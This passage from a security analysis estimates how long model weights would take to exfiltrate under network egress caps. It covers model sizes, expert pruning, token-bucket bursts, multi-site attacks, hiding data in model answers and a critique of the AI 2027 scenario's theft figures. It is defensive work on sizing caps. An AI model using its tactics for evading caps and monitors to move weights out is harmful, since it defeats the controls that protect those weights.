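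But 9.7 trillion is more than three times the size of Kimi K3, so the method extrapolates well beyond the open models. Better training data might also let a company store more facts in fewer parameters. Thompson, who maintains a public table of estimated model sizes, advises reading an entry of 2 trillion as anything from 1 to 3 trillion, or even up to 4, and any single figure for a closed model calls for at least that much caution.

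BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm Omdia that the largest frontier models have grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before. This conflicts less than it seems to with estimates of rapid growth, because the growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Google had already built an experimental MoE model with 1.6 trillion parameters by 2021, so the largest models had little growth to show after that, whereas growth is rapid when measured from the small flagship models of 2024.

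### Lower precision and the limits of memory

As parameter counts rose, the number of bits per parameter fell. Sixteen bits was still normal for large models in 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic and reported being the first to validate this at such a scale. In 2026, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 store their experts at 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8, or from 8 to 4, roughly halves the bytes needed per parameter.

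Storing each parameter in fewer bits has largely offset the growth in the number of parameters in DeepSeek's models. V3 takes about 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and the V4 Pro download is 865 GB. V4 Pro came out 16 months later and has 2.4 times as many parameters, but copying it would take less than 30 percent longer at the same transfer speed.

Developers care about bytes partly because accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, have limited memory. An inference server holds the whole model in this memory, along with temporary data for every conversation in progress. The operator therefore has to buy enough memory for the total parameters, even though the chips read and calculate with only the active parameters for each token.

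The Dell edition of Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips as suitable. With eight chips, such a server has a little over 2 TB of memory. K3 takes up 1.56 TB, which leaves some space for conversations. A full 8-bit version would need about 2.8 TB for the weights alone, so the operator would have to use a second server. The DeepSeek-V4 report also gives lower memory use as a reason for 4-bit experts. Existing chips have no higher peak speed with DeepSeek's mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers than with 8-bit numbers alone.

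Memory limits how large a model a company can serve cheaply, but the company can still build a larger one, because operators can spread a model over many machines. A larger system already exists in the rack of 72 NVIDIA chips from the generation before the B300, which has about 14 TB of memory in total. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 6 trillion parameters would fill less than half of it.

Because of this connection, lower precision may not shrink the weights. When developers halve the bytes per parameter, they can fit twice as many parameters in the same machine. DeepSeek's first model with 4-bit experts also had many more parameters than its predecessor. Moonshot moved to 4 bits with Kimi K2 Thinking, which had no more parameters than Kimi K2, but eight months later it released K3, which had many more. If developers keep using the memory they save for more parameters, the size of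 the weights will follow the memory of the machines that serve them more closely than it follows parameter count or precision.

### Three cases for the end of 2028

A simple growth formula combines the two trends:

S(t) = S₀ × (g × h)^t

S₀ is today's size, g is the yearly factor for the number of parameters, h is the yearly factor for bytes per parameter, and t is the time in years. If each year the number of parameters doubles and the bytes per parameter halve, g × h is 1 and the size does not change.

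Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, and Kimi K3, from July 2026, give a rough idea of the recent annual factors for open models. Parameters rose from 405 billion to 2.8 trillion, so g was about 2.6. Bytes per parameter fell from 2 to 0.56, so h was about 0.53. Multiplying the two gives growth in the size of the weights of about 1.4 times a year, from 810 GB to 1.56 TB over the two years.

Neither factor is likely to continue unchanged. Open models were partly catching up with closed ones, which already had more parameters in 2024. And another fall from 4 bits to 1 would probably ruin the model. The three cases below therefore use different assumptions, starting with a model of K3's size at the end of 2026:

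- **Low.** Parameters grow by 5 percent a year, as in Omdia's estimate, and developers get from 4 bits to about 3 over the two years.
- **Middle.** Parameters grow by 40 percent a year, and precision stays at 4 bits. This is about the growth rate from GPT-4 in early 2023 to a model with 6 trillion parameters at the end of 2026.
- **High.** Parameters grow by a factor of 2.15 a year, which makes ten times in three years, and precision stays at 4 bits. Erdil gave a 60 percent probability that growth after the next generation of models would be slower than this.

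| Case | g | h | Parameters after two years | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | | | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours |
| Low | 1.05 | 0.87 | 3.1 trillion | 1.3 TB | 2.9 hours |
| Middle | 1.4 | 1 | 5.5 trillion | 3.1 TB | 6.8 hours |
| High | 2.15 | 1 | 13 trillion | 7.2 TB | 16 hours |

The high case is plausible because xAI is already training a model with 10 trillion parameters, and 7.2 TB would fit in the memory of a current 72-chip rack. If developers also went back to 8 bits, the weights would take about 13 TB and fill almost the whole rack, leaving little memory for conversations. The middle case seems the most likely, but only weakly, because developers tend to change model size in jumps. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* noted that DeepSeek based every model from V3 until V4 on the same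 design. Its parameter count therefore did not change for over a year and then more than doubled.

The cases differ by a factor of more than five, and in the low case the weights become easier to steal, so a company should not count on growth to lengthen the transfer time under an existing cap.

The largest model may also not be the most valuable to a thief. *K2-Horizon* reports that its 375B model, which would occupy only about 210 GB at 4 bits, was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most tests of coding and multi-step computer tasks when it came out. Its main weakness was expert-level science. DeepSeek found that its smaller V4 Flash matches V4 Pro on several tests of multi-step computer tasks and comes close in reasoning when given more time to think, but knows fewer facts. A thief who mainly wanted a model that codes well could save a lot of time by taking a smaller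 one.

### Stealing only some of the experts

A thief could not steal a mixture-of-experts model's ability in one subject by copying a single expert, because an expert cannot run by itself. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert is a set of 44 million parameters in one layer, and its output is useless without the layers before and after it. Copying only the 37 billion active parameters would not work either, because the set of active parameters changes from token to token.

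A copy that lacks some experts is more plausible, since the router can choose among those that remain. Researchers call removing experts pruning, and they study it mainly to fit models onto smaller machines. How well it works depends on what the pruned model has to do.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports the most favorable result. Removing half the experts from two models, with 35 billion and 26 billion parameters, caused no statistically detectable loss on the main coding test. Almost all the damage was to other abilities. Removing half the experts from Kimi K3 would reduce the file from 1.56 TB to about 0.84 TB. The transfer time would fall by slightly less than half, because the attention layers and other shared parts would still have to be transferred.

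The losses are much larger when the goal is a general-purpose model. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) compares pruned versions of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small MoE model. With the paper's full method for choosing experts, the version with three quarters of the experts averaged 53.4 on general tests and 24.9 on mathematics. The version with half the experts averaged 39.1 and 12.9, and it scored 29.1 on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25.

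Some experts matter far more than others. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 6,000, raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three others raised it only to 8.71. A thief who took half the experts at random would have about a one in eight chance of getting all three important ones. The small increase to 8.71 does not prove that the other three experts were useless, because *Half the Experts, All the Code* found that a broken model can have lower perplexity than an intact one.

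Pruning experts does not reduce the compute a stolen model needs for each token, either. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines a version of GLM-4.7-Flash that keeps 48 of every 64 experts. The router still selects the same number of experts for each token, and each expert is the same size, so the number of active expert parameters does not change and the thief saves only memory and transfer time.

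Lowering precision is usually a better way to save bytes than pruning. In the coding experiments, pruning beat a low-precision copy of the full model only when fitting the full model into the same memory would have required less than 3 bits per parameter. Since the best open models already use about 4 bits, a thief who wanted a much smaller file might still have a reason to prune. The pruning results with measured test scores come from models with about 16 to 35 billion parameters, and larger models could tolerate pruning better or worse.

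A defender can reasonably assume that pruning saves little for a thief who wants the full range of a model's abilities. If the thief wants only one skill, it would be prudent to allow for a shrink factor k of up to about 2. The evidence that pruning does little damage is strongest for coding, which is close to the cyberattack skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.

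## Link capacity, the capped rate and the share an attacker can use

The rate in T = S / R could mean four different things, and on one connection they can differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand. Suppose a data center has an outbound link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and its operator limits outbound traffic to 1 Gb/s. One terabyte of weights would take the following times:

| Rate | What determines it | Example | Time for 1 TB |
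| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link capacity | The fiber and the equipment at its ends | 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds |
| Capped rate (R) | The operator's limit | 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
| Throughput of one transfer | Distance, software settings and lost data | 10.5 Mb/s | 8.8 days |
| Rate an attacker can use (f × R) | Other traffic and the risk of attracting attention | 100 Mb/s, if f is 0.1 | 22 hours |

The estimate should start from the capped rate, not from the speed of a single file transfer. An attacker who could use a tenth of the capped rate would exfiltrate the weights in less than a day, while timing one badly configured transfer could suggest almost nine days. Link capacity matters mainly because it becomes the limit if the cap fails or someone forgets to apply it to one of the links.

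### What the links can carry

IEEE (2024), the professional association that sets Ethernet standards, approved its latest standard for 400 and 800 Gb/s connections in February 2024. One 800 Gb/s port could send the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 in 16 seconds. A standard for twice that speed, 1.6 Tb/s, is nearly finished. In an August 2026 ballot, 86 percent approved the draft, with 185 comments still to consider, according to an email from D'Ambrosia (2026), who chairs the group writing the standard. Manufacturers have not waited for the final version, and Electronic Design's *2026 Ethernet Forecast* expected 1.6 Tb/s switches to ship in volume during 2026.

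Large AI sites have enormous numbers of these ports. In Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, each accelerator has an 800 Gb/s network link, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft Details Network Silicon and Data Center Architecture*. Microsoft's Scott Guthrie told interviewer Patel that a "one petabit network" would link neighboring Fairwater sites. At one petabit (a million gigabits) per second, K3's weights would cross in about 12 milliseconds. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of the company's data center regions.

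These figures describe private networks between a company's own sites. The capacity from a site to the public internet is presumably much smaller, and companies rarely publish it. But even a single modern port is fast enough to make the transfer time negligible, so any useful delay must come from a limit the operator imposes.

### A cap far below the link

Such a limit can be thousands of times lower than the link's capacity. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, studied limits on traffic between AI servers. The limits were meant to let a company prove that its chips were serving customers rather than training a new model, not to prevent theft. Their two servers had a 100 Gb/s link, and they proposed a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, or 8 megabits per second (Mb/s), which is 1/12,500 of the link's capacity. At that rate, a terabyte would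 take 11.6 days to transfer instead of 80 seconds.

But their monitoring software only measured traffic and raised alerts. It took a sample every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages. A server could send its whole five-minute allowance of 300 megabytes in 24 milliseconds, and the average would still be 1 megabyte per second. If nothing blocked the excess, the server could send a terabyte in 80 seconds, and even an alert at the first sample would leave the defenders only about a minute to respond. R should therefore be a limit that the equipment enforces, not an alert threshold.

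The prototype also exceeded its own limit whenever a server loaded a model. At 1 megabyte per second, loading Kimi K3 would take 18 days, so an operator would have to make an exception or put the limit somewhere else. If an exception also lets data out, R is the full link capacity while the exception lasts.

### Why one long-distance connection is slow

Most file transfers use TCP, a protocol that splits data into packets and has the receiver confirm their arrival. The window is the most unconfirmed data the sender can have in transit at once. After sending a full window, the sender must wait for a confirmation, which arrives one round trip after the data left. A connection therefore cannot carry more than one window of data per round trip.

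To keep a link busy, the window has to be at least as large as the bandwidth-delay product, which is the link's rate multiplied by the round-trip time. ESnet's *Background Information*, a guide from a US research network, works this out for a 1 Gb/s link with a round trip of 50 milliseconds:

1,000,000,000 bits per second × 0.05 seconds / 8 = 6.25 megabytes

Borman, Braden and colleagues explain in *TCP Extensions for High Performance* (2014) that the original version of TCP allowed a window of only 64 kibibytes (65,536 bytes). Sending one such window every 50 milliseconds gives 10.5 Mb/s, the figure in the table above, or about 1 percent of the link's capacity. An extension raised the maximum to one gibibyte, and current operating systems adjust the window automatically, but their default maximum is still too small for many fast, long paths. ESnet found that raising the maximum from 32 to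 64 megabytes nearly doubled the speed between two servers 75 milliseconds apart.

Packet loss is another cause. Older versions of TCP treat a missing packet as a sign of congestion and slow down sharply, then take many round trips to recover. The Mathis equation gives the approximate maximum, where p is the fraction of packets lost:

throughput = packet size / (round-trip time × √p)

ESnet's *Packet Loss* (2025) describes a faulty router card that lost one packet in 22,000. With ESnet's large 9,000-byte packets and a 50-millisecond round trip, the equation gives a rate of about 210 Mb/s, though the servers had 10 Gb/s connections. With ordinary 1,500-byte packets, it gives 36 Mb/s.

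Packet headers, which hold addresses and control information, also use some of the capacity. They take up about 52 bytes of a typical 1,500-byte packet, which adds less than 4 percent to the transfer time.

### Why the shortfall is no defense

Someone can speed up a transfer by changing the settings, using a version of TCP that tolerates packet loss, or opening several connections at once. These measures are routine in scientific computing, and ESnet says proper configuration can make transfers up to 100 times faster.

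*Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (Sarpkaya, Francini and colleagues, 2026) tested how predictable large transfers can be. The researchers simultaneously sent eight 1 TB files between sites in the American Midwest, each over its own 20 Gb/s circuit. A file took about 8 minutes, compared with the 6 minutes 40 seconds calculated from S / R. The network lost packets for reasons the researchers could not fully trace. In a separate test, CUBIC, the most common version of TCP, could not sustain 80 Gb/s because it treated these losses as signs of congestion. BBRv1, a version that reacts less to losses, sustained that rate and also filled a 20 Gb/s circuit with a single connection.

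Under a strict cap, the shortfall mostly disappears. At 10 Mb/s and 50 milliseconds, the bandwidth-delay product is 62,500 bytes, which fits even in TCP's original window. ESnet's faulty router card would not slow this transfer much, since the Mathis limit of 36 Mb/s is well above the cap. A defender should therefore assume that a transfer can reach R.

### How a cap treats bursts

Ordinary traffic is uneven, so operators usually let it exceed the average rate for a while. The standard method is the token bucket. Tokens arrive in an imaginary bucket at a constant rate R, and the bucket holds at most B tokens. Sending one bit uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the equipment either delays further data until new tokens arrive or discards it.

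An attacker who starts with a full bucket has B tokens, and R × t more arrive in time t. The most that can leave is therefore B + R × t, a bound that the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves. Setting this equal to S gives the transfer time:

T = (S − B) / R

For one terabyte at 10 Mb/s with no burst allowance, T is 9.3 days. With an allowance of 100 GB, only 900 GB have to leave at the capped rate, so T is 8.3 days. The Tor Project's *Network background* gives the time a burst can run at full speed on a link of capacity M as B / (M − R). At 100 Gb/s this is eight seconds, during which a tenth of the weights leaves.

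The token bucket limits how much unused allowance an attacker can save up. Once it is full, further tokens are lost, so waiting longer does not allow a larger burst. But the bucket has to be small compared with the weights. A 1 TB burst allowance would make a 10 Mb/s cap useless for protecting a 1 TB model.

An operator can also combine two buckets, a small one that limits the peak rate and a large one that limits the average. Adding a peak limit of 1 Gb/s to the example would stretch the 100 GB burst from eight seconds to 13 minutes. The whole transfer would still take 8.3 days, but defenders would have more time to react before the attacker had sent the first 100 GB.

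### Daily limits and per-second limits

A cap of 10 Mb/s and a limit of 108 GB a day allow the same average rate, but the daily limit can let much more data out in a short time. If the daily count resets at midnight, an attacker can send 108 GB just before midnight and another 108 GB just after.

The table compares five limits with this average on a 100 Gb/s link. The smaller file is about the size of the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model at 4 bits. The times assume the attacker gets the entire allowance.

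| Limit | Time for 210 GB | Time for 1 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Mb/s at every moment | 1.9 days | 9.3 days |
| 10 Mb/s with a 100 GB burst allowance | 1 day | 8.3 days |
| 108 GB in any 24 hours | 1 day | 9 days |
| 108 GB per calendar day | 17 seconds | 8 days |
| 3.24 TB per 30-day month | 17 seconds | 80 seconds |

For the 1 TB file, the choice between the daily limits and the per-second cap changes the estimated time by little more than a day. For the smaller file, the calendar-day limit causes almost no delay. A volume limit is useful only if the weights are several times larger than the amount it allows in one period. Counting over any 24 hours, instead of resetting at midnight, removes the double allowance around midnight.

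### Several sites with the same weights

Companies that serve a model from several data centers usually keep a full copy of the weights in each. If each site has its own cap of R, an attacker who controls N sites can take a different part of the weights from each and join the parts afterwards. The combined rate is then N × R, so the worst-case time to exfiltrate weights of size S is S / (N × R).

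The burst allowances also add up. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the general rule that N flows, each limited to rate R and burst B, can together reach a rate of N × R and a burst of N × B. For 1 TB, with a cap of 10 Mb/s at each site, this gives:

| Sites compromised | No burst allowance | 100 GB burst allowance at each site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.3 days | 8.3 days |
| 2 | 4.6 days | 3.7 days |
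| 5 | 1.9 days | 22 hours |
| 10 | 22 hours | 8 seconds |

The burst allowance shortens the transfer by one day at a single site. With ten sites, the bursts alone are enough to send the whole file, so the cap no longer gives any protection.

The same division applies inside a data center if the operator caps each server separately. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an extreme case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. At 10 Mb/s per server, they would leak a terabyte in 80 seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

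Compromising every site is harder than compromising one, but perhaps not ten times harder, because a company's data centers tend to run the same software and a single flaw may give access to several. A cautious estimate therefore uses the sum of the caps at all sites that one attacker could plausibly reach. An operator can keep additional sites from shortening the estimate by capping their total rate. If ten sites shared 10 Mb/s, each could have 1 Mb/s, and the worst case, in which the attacker uses all ten, would again be 9.3 days. With fixed shares, however, a busy site cannot use the capacity an idle one leaves over.

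### The full formula

With the shrink factor and the usable share, the formula is:

T = S / (k × f × R)

- S is the size in bits of the smallest working copy that the attacker can reach.
- k is how many times smaller the attacker makes that copy before sending it. If the attacker sends it unchanged, k is 1.
- f is the fraction of the capped rate that carries weight data, between 0 and 1.
- R is the capped rate in bits per second, added up over all compromised sites.

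Kimi K3's weights have a size S of 12.5 trillion bits. With a cap R of 100 Mb/s, a usable share f of a tenth and a shrink factor k of 2, k × f × R is 20 million bits per second, so the transfer time T is 7.2 days. If there is also a burst allowance B and the attacker can use the same share of it, T = (S / (k × f) − B) / R, where B and R are totals across the sites.

The defender knows S and sets R, but k and f depend largely on the attacker. Errors in k and f multiply, so if both are twice what the defender assumed, the transfer takes a quarter of the expected time.

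Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula for an attacker who hides data in a model's answers to accounts under the attacker's control:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model and c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so c equals 1 / k. E is the data sent to each user per day, N here is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data. E × N × s corresponds to f × R. If the cap matches normal traffic, f is the attacker's share of all accounts multiplied by s. An attacker with 1 percent of the accounts who could use a tenth of each answer would have an f of 0.001. Doubling the cap would not help this attacker, because f would halve, but it would help one who can send extra traffic without more accounts.

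Defenders can reduce f by checking that answers came from the model, and Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this could slow a theft more than 200-fold. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) notes that this check cannot reduce f to zero, because an inference server has to send responses.

Setting f to 1 gives the shortest time the cap permits for a given k, whether or not anyone is monitoring the traffic. This is pessimistic for a busy service, where a transfer at the full rate would leave no capacity for customers' answers. A smaller f makes T longer, but the result then also depends on whether the defenders can keep the attacker to that share.

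## Transfer times for weights from 300 gigabytes to 10 terabytes

The table applies T = S / R to six sizes and six rates. The times hold if the attacker uses the full capped rate and sends the copy unchanged (f and k are both 1), and if the cap has no burst allowance.

| Size | 1 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 TB | 28 days | 2.8 days | 6.7 hours | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |
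| 0.6 TB | 56 days | 5.6 days | 13.3 hours | 80 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 1 TB | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 2 TB | 185 days | 18.5 days | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 5 TB | 463 days | 46 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 10 TB | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

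Among the models anyone can download, Kimi K2 Thinking belongs in the 0.6 TB row and Kimi K3 falls between 1 and 2 TB. Mistral Large 4 would take up 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter. Closed frontier models probably belong in the lower half of the table.

The table also works for some other values of f and k. If an attacker can fill only a tenth of the cap, the transfer time is one column to the left, because a tenth of 1 Gb/s is 100 Mb/s. If an attacker halves the size of the copy, a 10 TB model would take the time listed for 5 TB.

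### Three cases

Suppose a network cap limits the transfer of a 0.6 TB model to 100 Mb/s, roughly the speed of a home broadband connection. The file is 4.8 trillion bits, so the transfer would take 48,000 seconds, or 13.3 hours. If it started at 6 p.m., it would finish at 7:20 the next morning, before most of the day staff arrived.

A 2 TB model takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days, to transfer under a cap of 10 Mb/s. The attacker receives 108 GB a day, so defenders who stopped the transfer after a week would have lost 756 GB, or 38 percent of the model.

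A 5 TB model takes 463 days to copy at 1 Mb/s, and by then it could be out of date. Kimi K3, which is less than a third of that size, would take 144 days. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that a newer version came out 101 days after K3. A thief who started copying K3 on its release day would have had 70 percent of it by then. Smaller updates can come faster. According to Stanciuc, Mistral raised Large 4's coding and cyber defense scores with three weeks of extra training.

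At 100 Gb/s, every transfer in the table takes seconds or minutes. At 1 Gb/s, they all finish within a day. At 10 Mb/s, they take between three days and three months. Only the two largest models at 1 Mb/s take more than a year.

### Why the rate matters more than the size

A tenfold change in size changes the transfer time by the same factor as a tenfold change in rate, but the rate can vary much more. The sizes in the table span a factor of 33 and the rates span a factor of 100,000, so the times range from 24 seconds to two and a half years, a factor of 3.3 million.

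Mistakes about size usually matter less than mistakes about bandwidth. An estimate is up to four times too long if it assumes 16 bits per parameter when the attacker can reach a 4-bit copy, but 10,000 times too long if it assumes a 10 Mb/s cap when one 100 Gb/s link has no cap. For a 2 TB model, correcting the first mistake reduces the estimate from 18.5 days to 4.6 days, while correcting the second reduces it to less than three minutes.

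Of the two variables, a defender can change only the rate at will. But once a company has set a cap and checked that it covers every link, R is fixed and the factor of 100,000 no longer matters.

### Finding the cap for a target time

The rearranged formula, R = S / T, gives the highest cap for any target time. For 5 TB to take at least 90 days:

R = 40 trillion bits / 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 5.1 million bits per second

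That is 5.1 Mb/s, or about 56 GB a day. With the size in terabytes and the time in days, the calculation becomes:

R in Mb/s ≈ 92.6 × S / T

The next table gives the highest cap for several target times, again with f and k equal to 1.

| Size | At least 1 day | At least 7 days | At least 30 days | At least 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 TB | 28 Mb/s | 4.0 Mb/s | 0.93 Mb/s | 0.31 Mb/s |
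| 0.6 TB | 56 Mb/s | 7.9 Mb/s | 1.9 Mb/s | 0.62 Mb/s |
| 1 TB | 93 Mb/s | 13 Mb/s | 3.1 Mb/s | 1.0 Mb/s |
| 2 TB | 185 Mb/s | 26 Mb/s | 6.2 Mb/s | 2.1 Mb/s |
| 5 TB | 463 Mb/s | 66 Mb/s | 15 Mb/s | 5.1 Mb/s |
| 10 TB | 926 Mb/s | 132 Mb/s | 31 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s |

Making exfiltration take one day requires only a loose cap on outbound traffic, more than 90 Mb/s even for a 1 TB model. Making it take 90 days for the same model lowers the cap to about 1 Mb/s, or 11 GB a day, for everything that the capped systems send out.

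The cap has to be based on the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights. Suppose the 5 TB file in the example holds 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, and an inference server elsewhere in the company stores a mostly 4-bit version of about 2.8 TB. At 5.1 Mb/s, the smaller version would take about 50 days to copy. To stretch that to 90 days, the company would have to lower the cap to 2.9 Mb/s.

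### When the size and the rate are both uncertain

Outsiders usually have to estimate both numbers. Suppose someone thinks that a company's weights occupy 1.5 to 6 TB and that its cap is between 10 and 100 Mb/s. The shortest time comes from the smallest size and the highest rate, and the longest time comes from the opposite pair:

- 1.5 TB at 100 Mb/s takes 33 hours.
- 6 TB at 10 Mb/s takes 56 days.

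The sizes differ by a factor of 4 and the rates by a factor of 10, so the times differ by a factor of 40.

Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires the size and the rate to be at the ends of their ranges at once. A narrower range follows if the two errors are independent and each original range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the width of the 90 percent range for T is:

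ln(width) = √((ln 4)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 2.69

This is a factor of about 15. The middle estimate, for 3 TB at 32 Mb/s, is 8.8 days, and the range is about 2.3 to 34 days. Averaging the two extremes would give 28 days, more than three times the middle estimate.

Learning the exact cap would reduce the factor of 15 to 4, while learning the exact size of the weights would reduce it only to 10.

The short end of the range is more useful than the middle for judging whether a limit is safe. If defenders need a week to respond, there is a substantial chance that the transfer would finish first, even though the middle estimate is 8.8 days.

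### The two-month standard in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario, published in April 2025, in which OpenBrain, a leading American AI company, races a Chinese rival. A supplement to it contains forecasts of model size and of the transfer rates a thief would need.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) adapts RAND's five security levels to the theft of weights. At each level, a company has a 95 percent chance of stopping a certain class of attacker from stealing its best model's weights in under two months. The attackers range from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the most capable states, with up to $1 billion for a single operation.

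Under the two-month standard, a thief has to copy at least half the weights per month, so the minimum transfer rate depends on the model's size. The table compares Dean's rates with these minimums, calculated with 30-day months.

| Date | Size at 8 bits | Dean's rate (TB/month) | Half the size (TB/month) | Half the size per month, in Mb/s | Time at Dean's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
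| December 2024 | 1 TB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 months |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 | 2 | 6.2 | 4 months |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 | 4 | 12.3 | 3.2 months |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 | 5 | 15.4 | 2 months |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 | 4 | 12.3 | 2 months |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2 months |

Four of the six rates are correct, but those for December 2025 and December 2026 are too low. They would fit models of 2 TB and 5 TB, so Dean may have calculated them from those smaller sizes. A second version of the table in the same appendix gives 2 TB for December 2024 but keeps the rate of 0.5 TB a month, which would also be too low, at half the correct rate.

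A defender could safely use the low rates as caps, since a theft would then take longer than two months. But these rates make theft look easier than it would be under the forecast's own assumptions, by a factor of 2 for December 2025 and 1.6 for December 2026.

Another slip is Dean's claim that stealing research insights requires about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. Dean's figures, 1 KB and 2 TB a month, differ by a factor of two billion. The correction strengthens Dean's point that research insights are much harder to protect than weights.

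Half the size per month is also the lowest rate that could succeed, because it assumes the thief copies for the full two months. A thief who needed the first month to break in would have to copy twice as fast during the second.

Dean expected models to shrink after April 2027 because AI systems doing AI research would find more efficient designs. In the forecast, the size falls from 10 TB to 5 TB in eight months. With a cap of 15.4 Mb/s, the transfer time would fall from two months to one, so a company would have to halve the cap to maintain the same protection.

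### The forecast for December 2026

At 8 bits per parameter, Dean's 8 TB corresponds to a model with about 8 trillion parameters. In August, 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times story, gave industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5.

The first estimate matches the forecast exactly. But if Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, as the blog ai.rud.is reported, they have the same number of parameters, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

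Other companies are working on models of this size or larger. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is training one with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026). 凤凰网科技 added that the project was at an early stage and its exact size was not yet settled. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 10 terabytes, which matches Dean's figure for April 2027.

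Dean's parameter count therefore looks plausible for the largest closed models, but the size in bytes could be too high. In the mostly 4-bit format that the leading open models now use, 8 trillion parameters would take up about 4.5 TB. Transferring that in two months would require 2.2 TB a month, or 6.9 Mb/s. This happens to be close to the 2.5 TB a month that Dean's appendix gives for December 2026. If Anthropic instead runs an 8-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, Dean's size is right and exceeds the 1.5 to 6 TB that seemed a fair assumption for closed models.

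Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, is about a fifth of the forecast size. Making its theft take at least two months would require a cap of 2.4 Mb/s. Under a cap of 12.3 Mb/s, which meets that standard for an 8 TB model, an attacker could copy K3 in less than 12 days.

Egress limits came sooner than forecast. Dean expected leading companies to have a strong enough reason to restrict fast connections out of their data centers in 2026, but Anthropic announced its first limits in May 2025, a month after the forecast came out.

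### How fast the fictional theft runs

In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027. About 25 servers each send about 4 percent of a 3 TB file at just under 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gb/s). The active part of the operation, from the first compromised server to the last byte sent, takes less than two hours.

The timing is consistent with these numbers, although the rounding is loose. In the scenario, each server's share is about 100 GB, but 25 such shares make only 2.5 TB, and four percent of 3 TB is 120 GB. A 120 GB share takes two minutes to send at 1 GB per second. The whole transfer would therefore take two minutes if all 25 servers sent their shares at once, or 50 minutes if they took turns. Either way, more than an hour would be left for the rest of the operation.

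All 25 servers sending at once would transfer 25 gigabytes per second, a quarter of the data center's outbound capacity in the scenario. For the same 3 TB to take two months, the cap would have to be 4.6 Mb/s, about 170,000 times lower than that capacity.

Agent-2's file size is harder to reconcile with the forecast, which puts the best models' weights at 8 TB in December 2026 and 10 TB in April 2027. Agent-2 is OpenBrain's best model in February, yet its file is only 3 TB. An 8 TB file would take just over five minutes to transfer if all the servers sent at once and 2.2 hours if they took turns. A larger file would therefore exceed the two-hour limit only if few servers were sending at the same time.

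### Three months for the next model

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of its fast external connections after the theft. A footnote gives the size of the next model, Agent-3, as about 10 TB "at full precision" and estimates that a similar theft would now take more than three months. Transferring 10 TB takes at least 90 days if the total outbound rate is no higher than 10.3 Mb/s, or 111 GB a day. At 10 Mb/s, it would take 93 days.

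The phrase "full precision" makes this less reassuring. If it means 16 bits, Agent-3 has 5 trillion parameters, and a mostly 4-bit copy would be about 2.8 TB and take 26 days to transfer at 10 Mb/s. Dean's table, which gives 10 TB at 8 bits for April 2027, suggests that Agent-3 has 10 trillion parameters. A mostly 4-bit copy would then be about 5.6 TB and take 52 days. In both cases, a thief with access to such a copy could transfer it in less than two months, so the cap would fail even the two-month standard.

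The three-month figure also applies only to the slower connections. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps the fast links between the data centers that train its models, because slowing the exchange of weights between them would hold back its research too much. It protects these links with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption.

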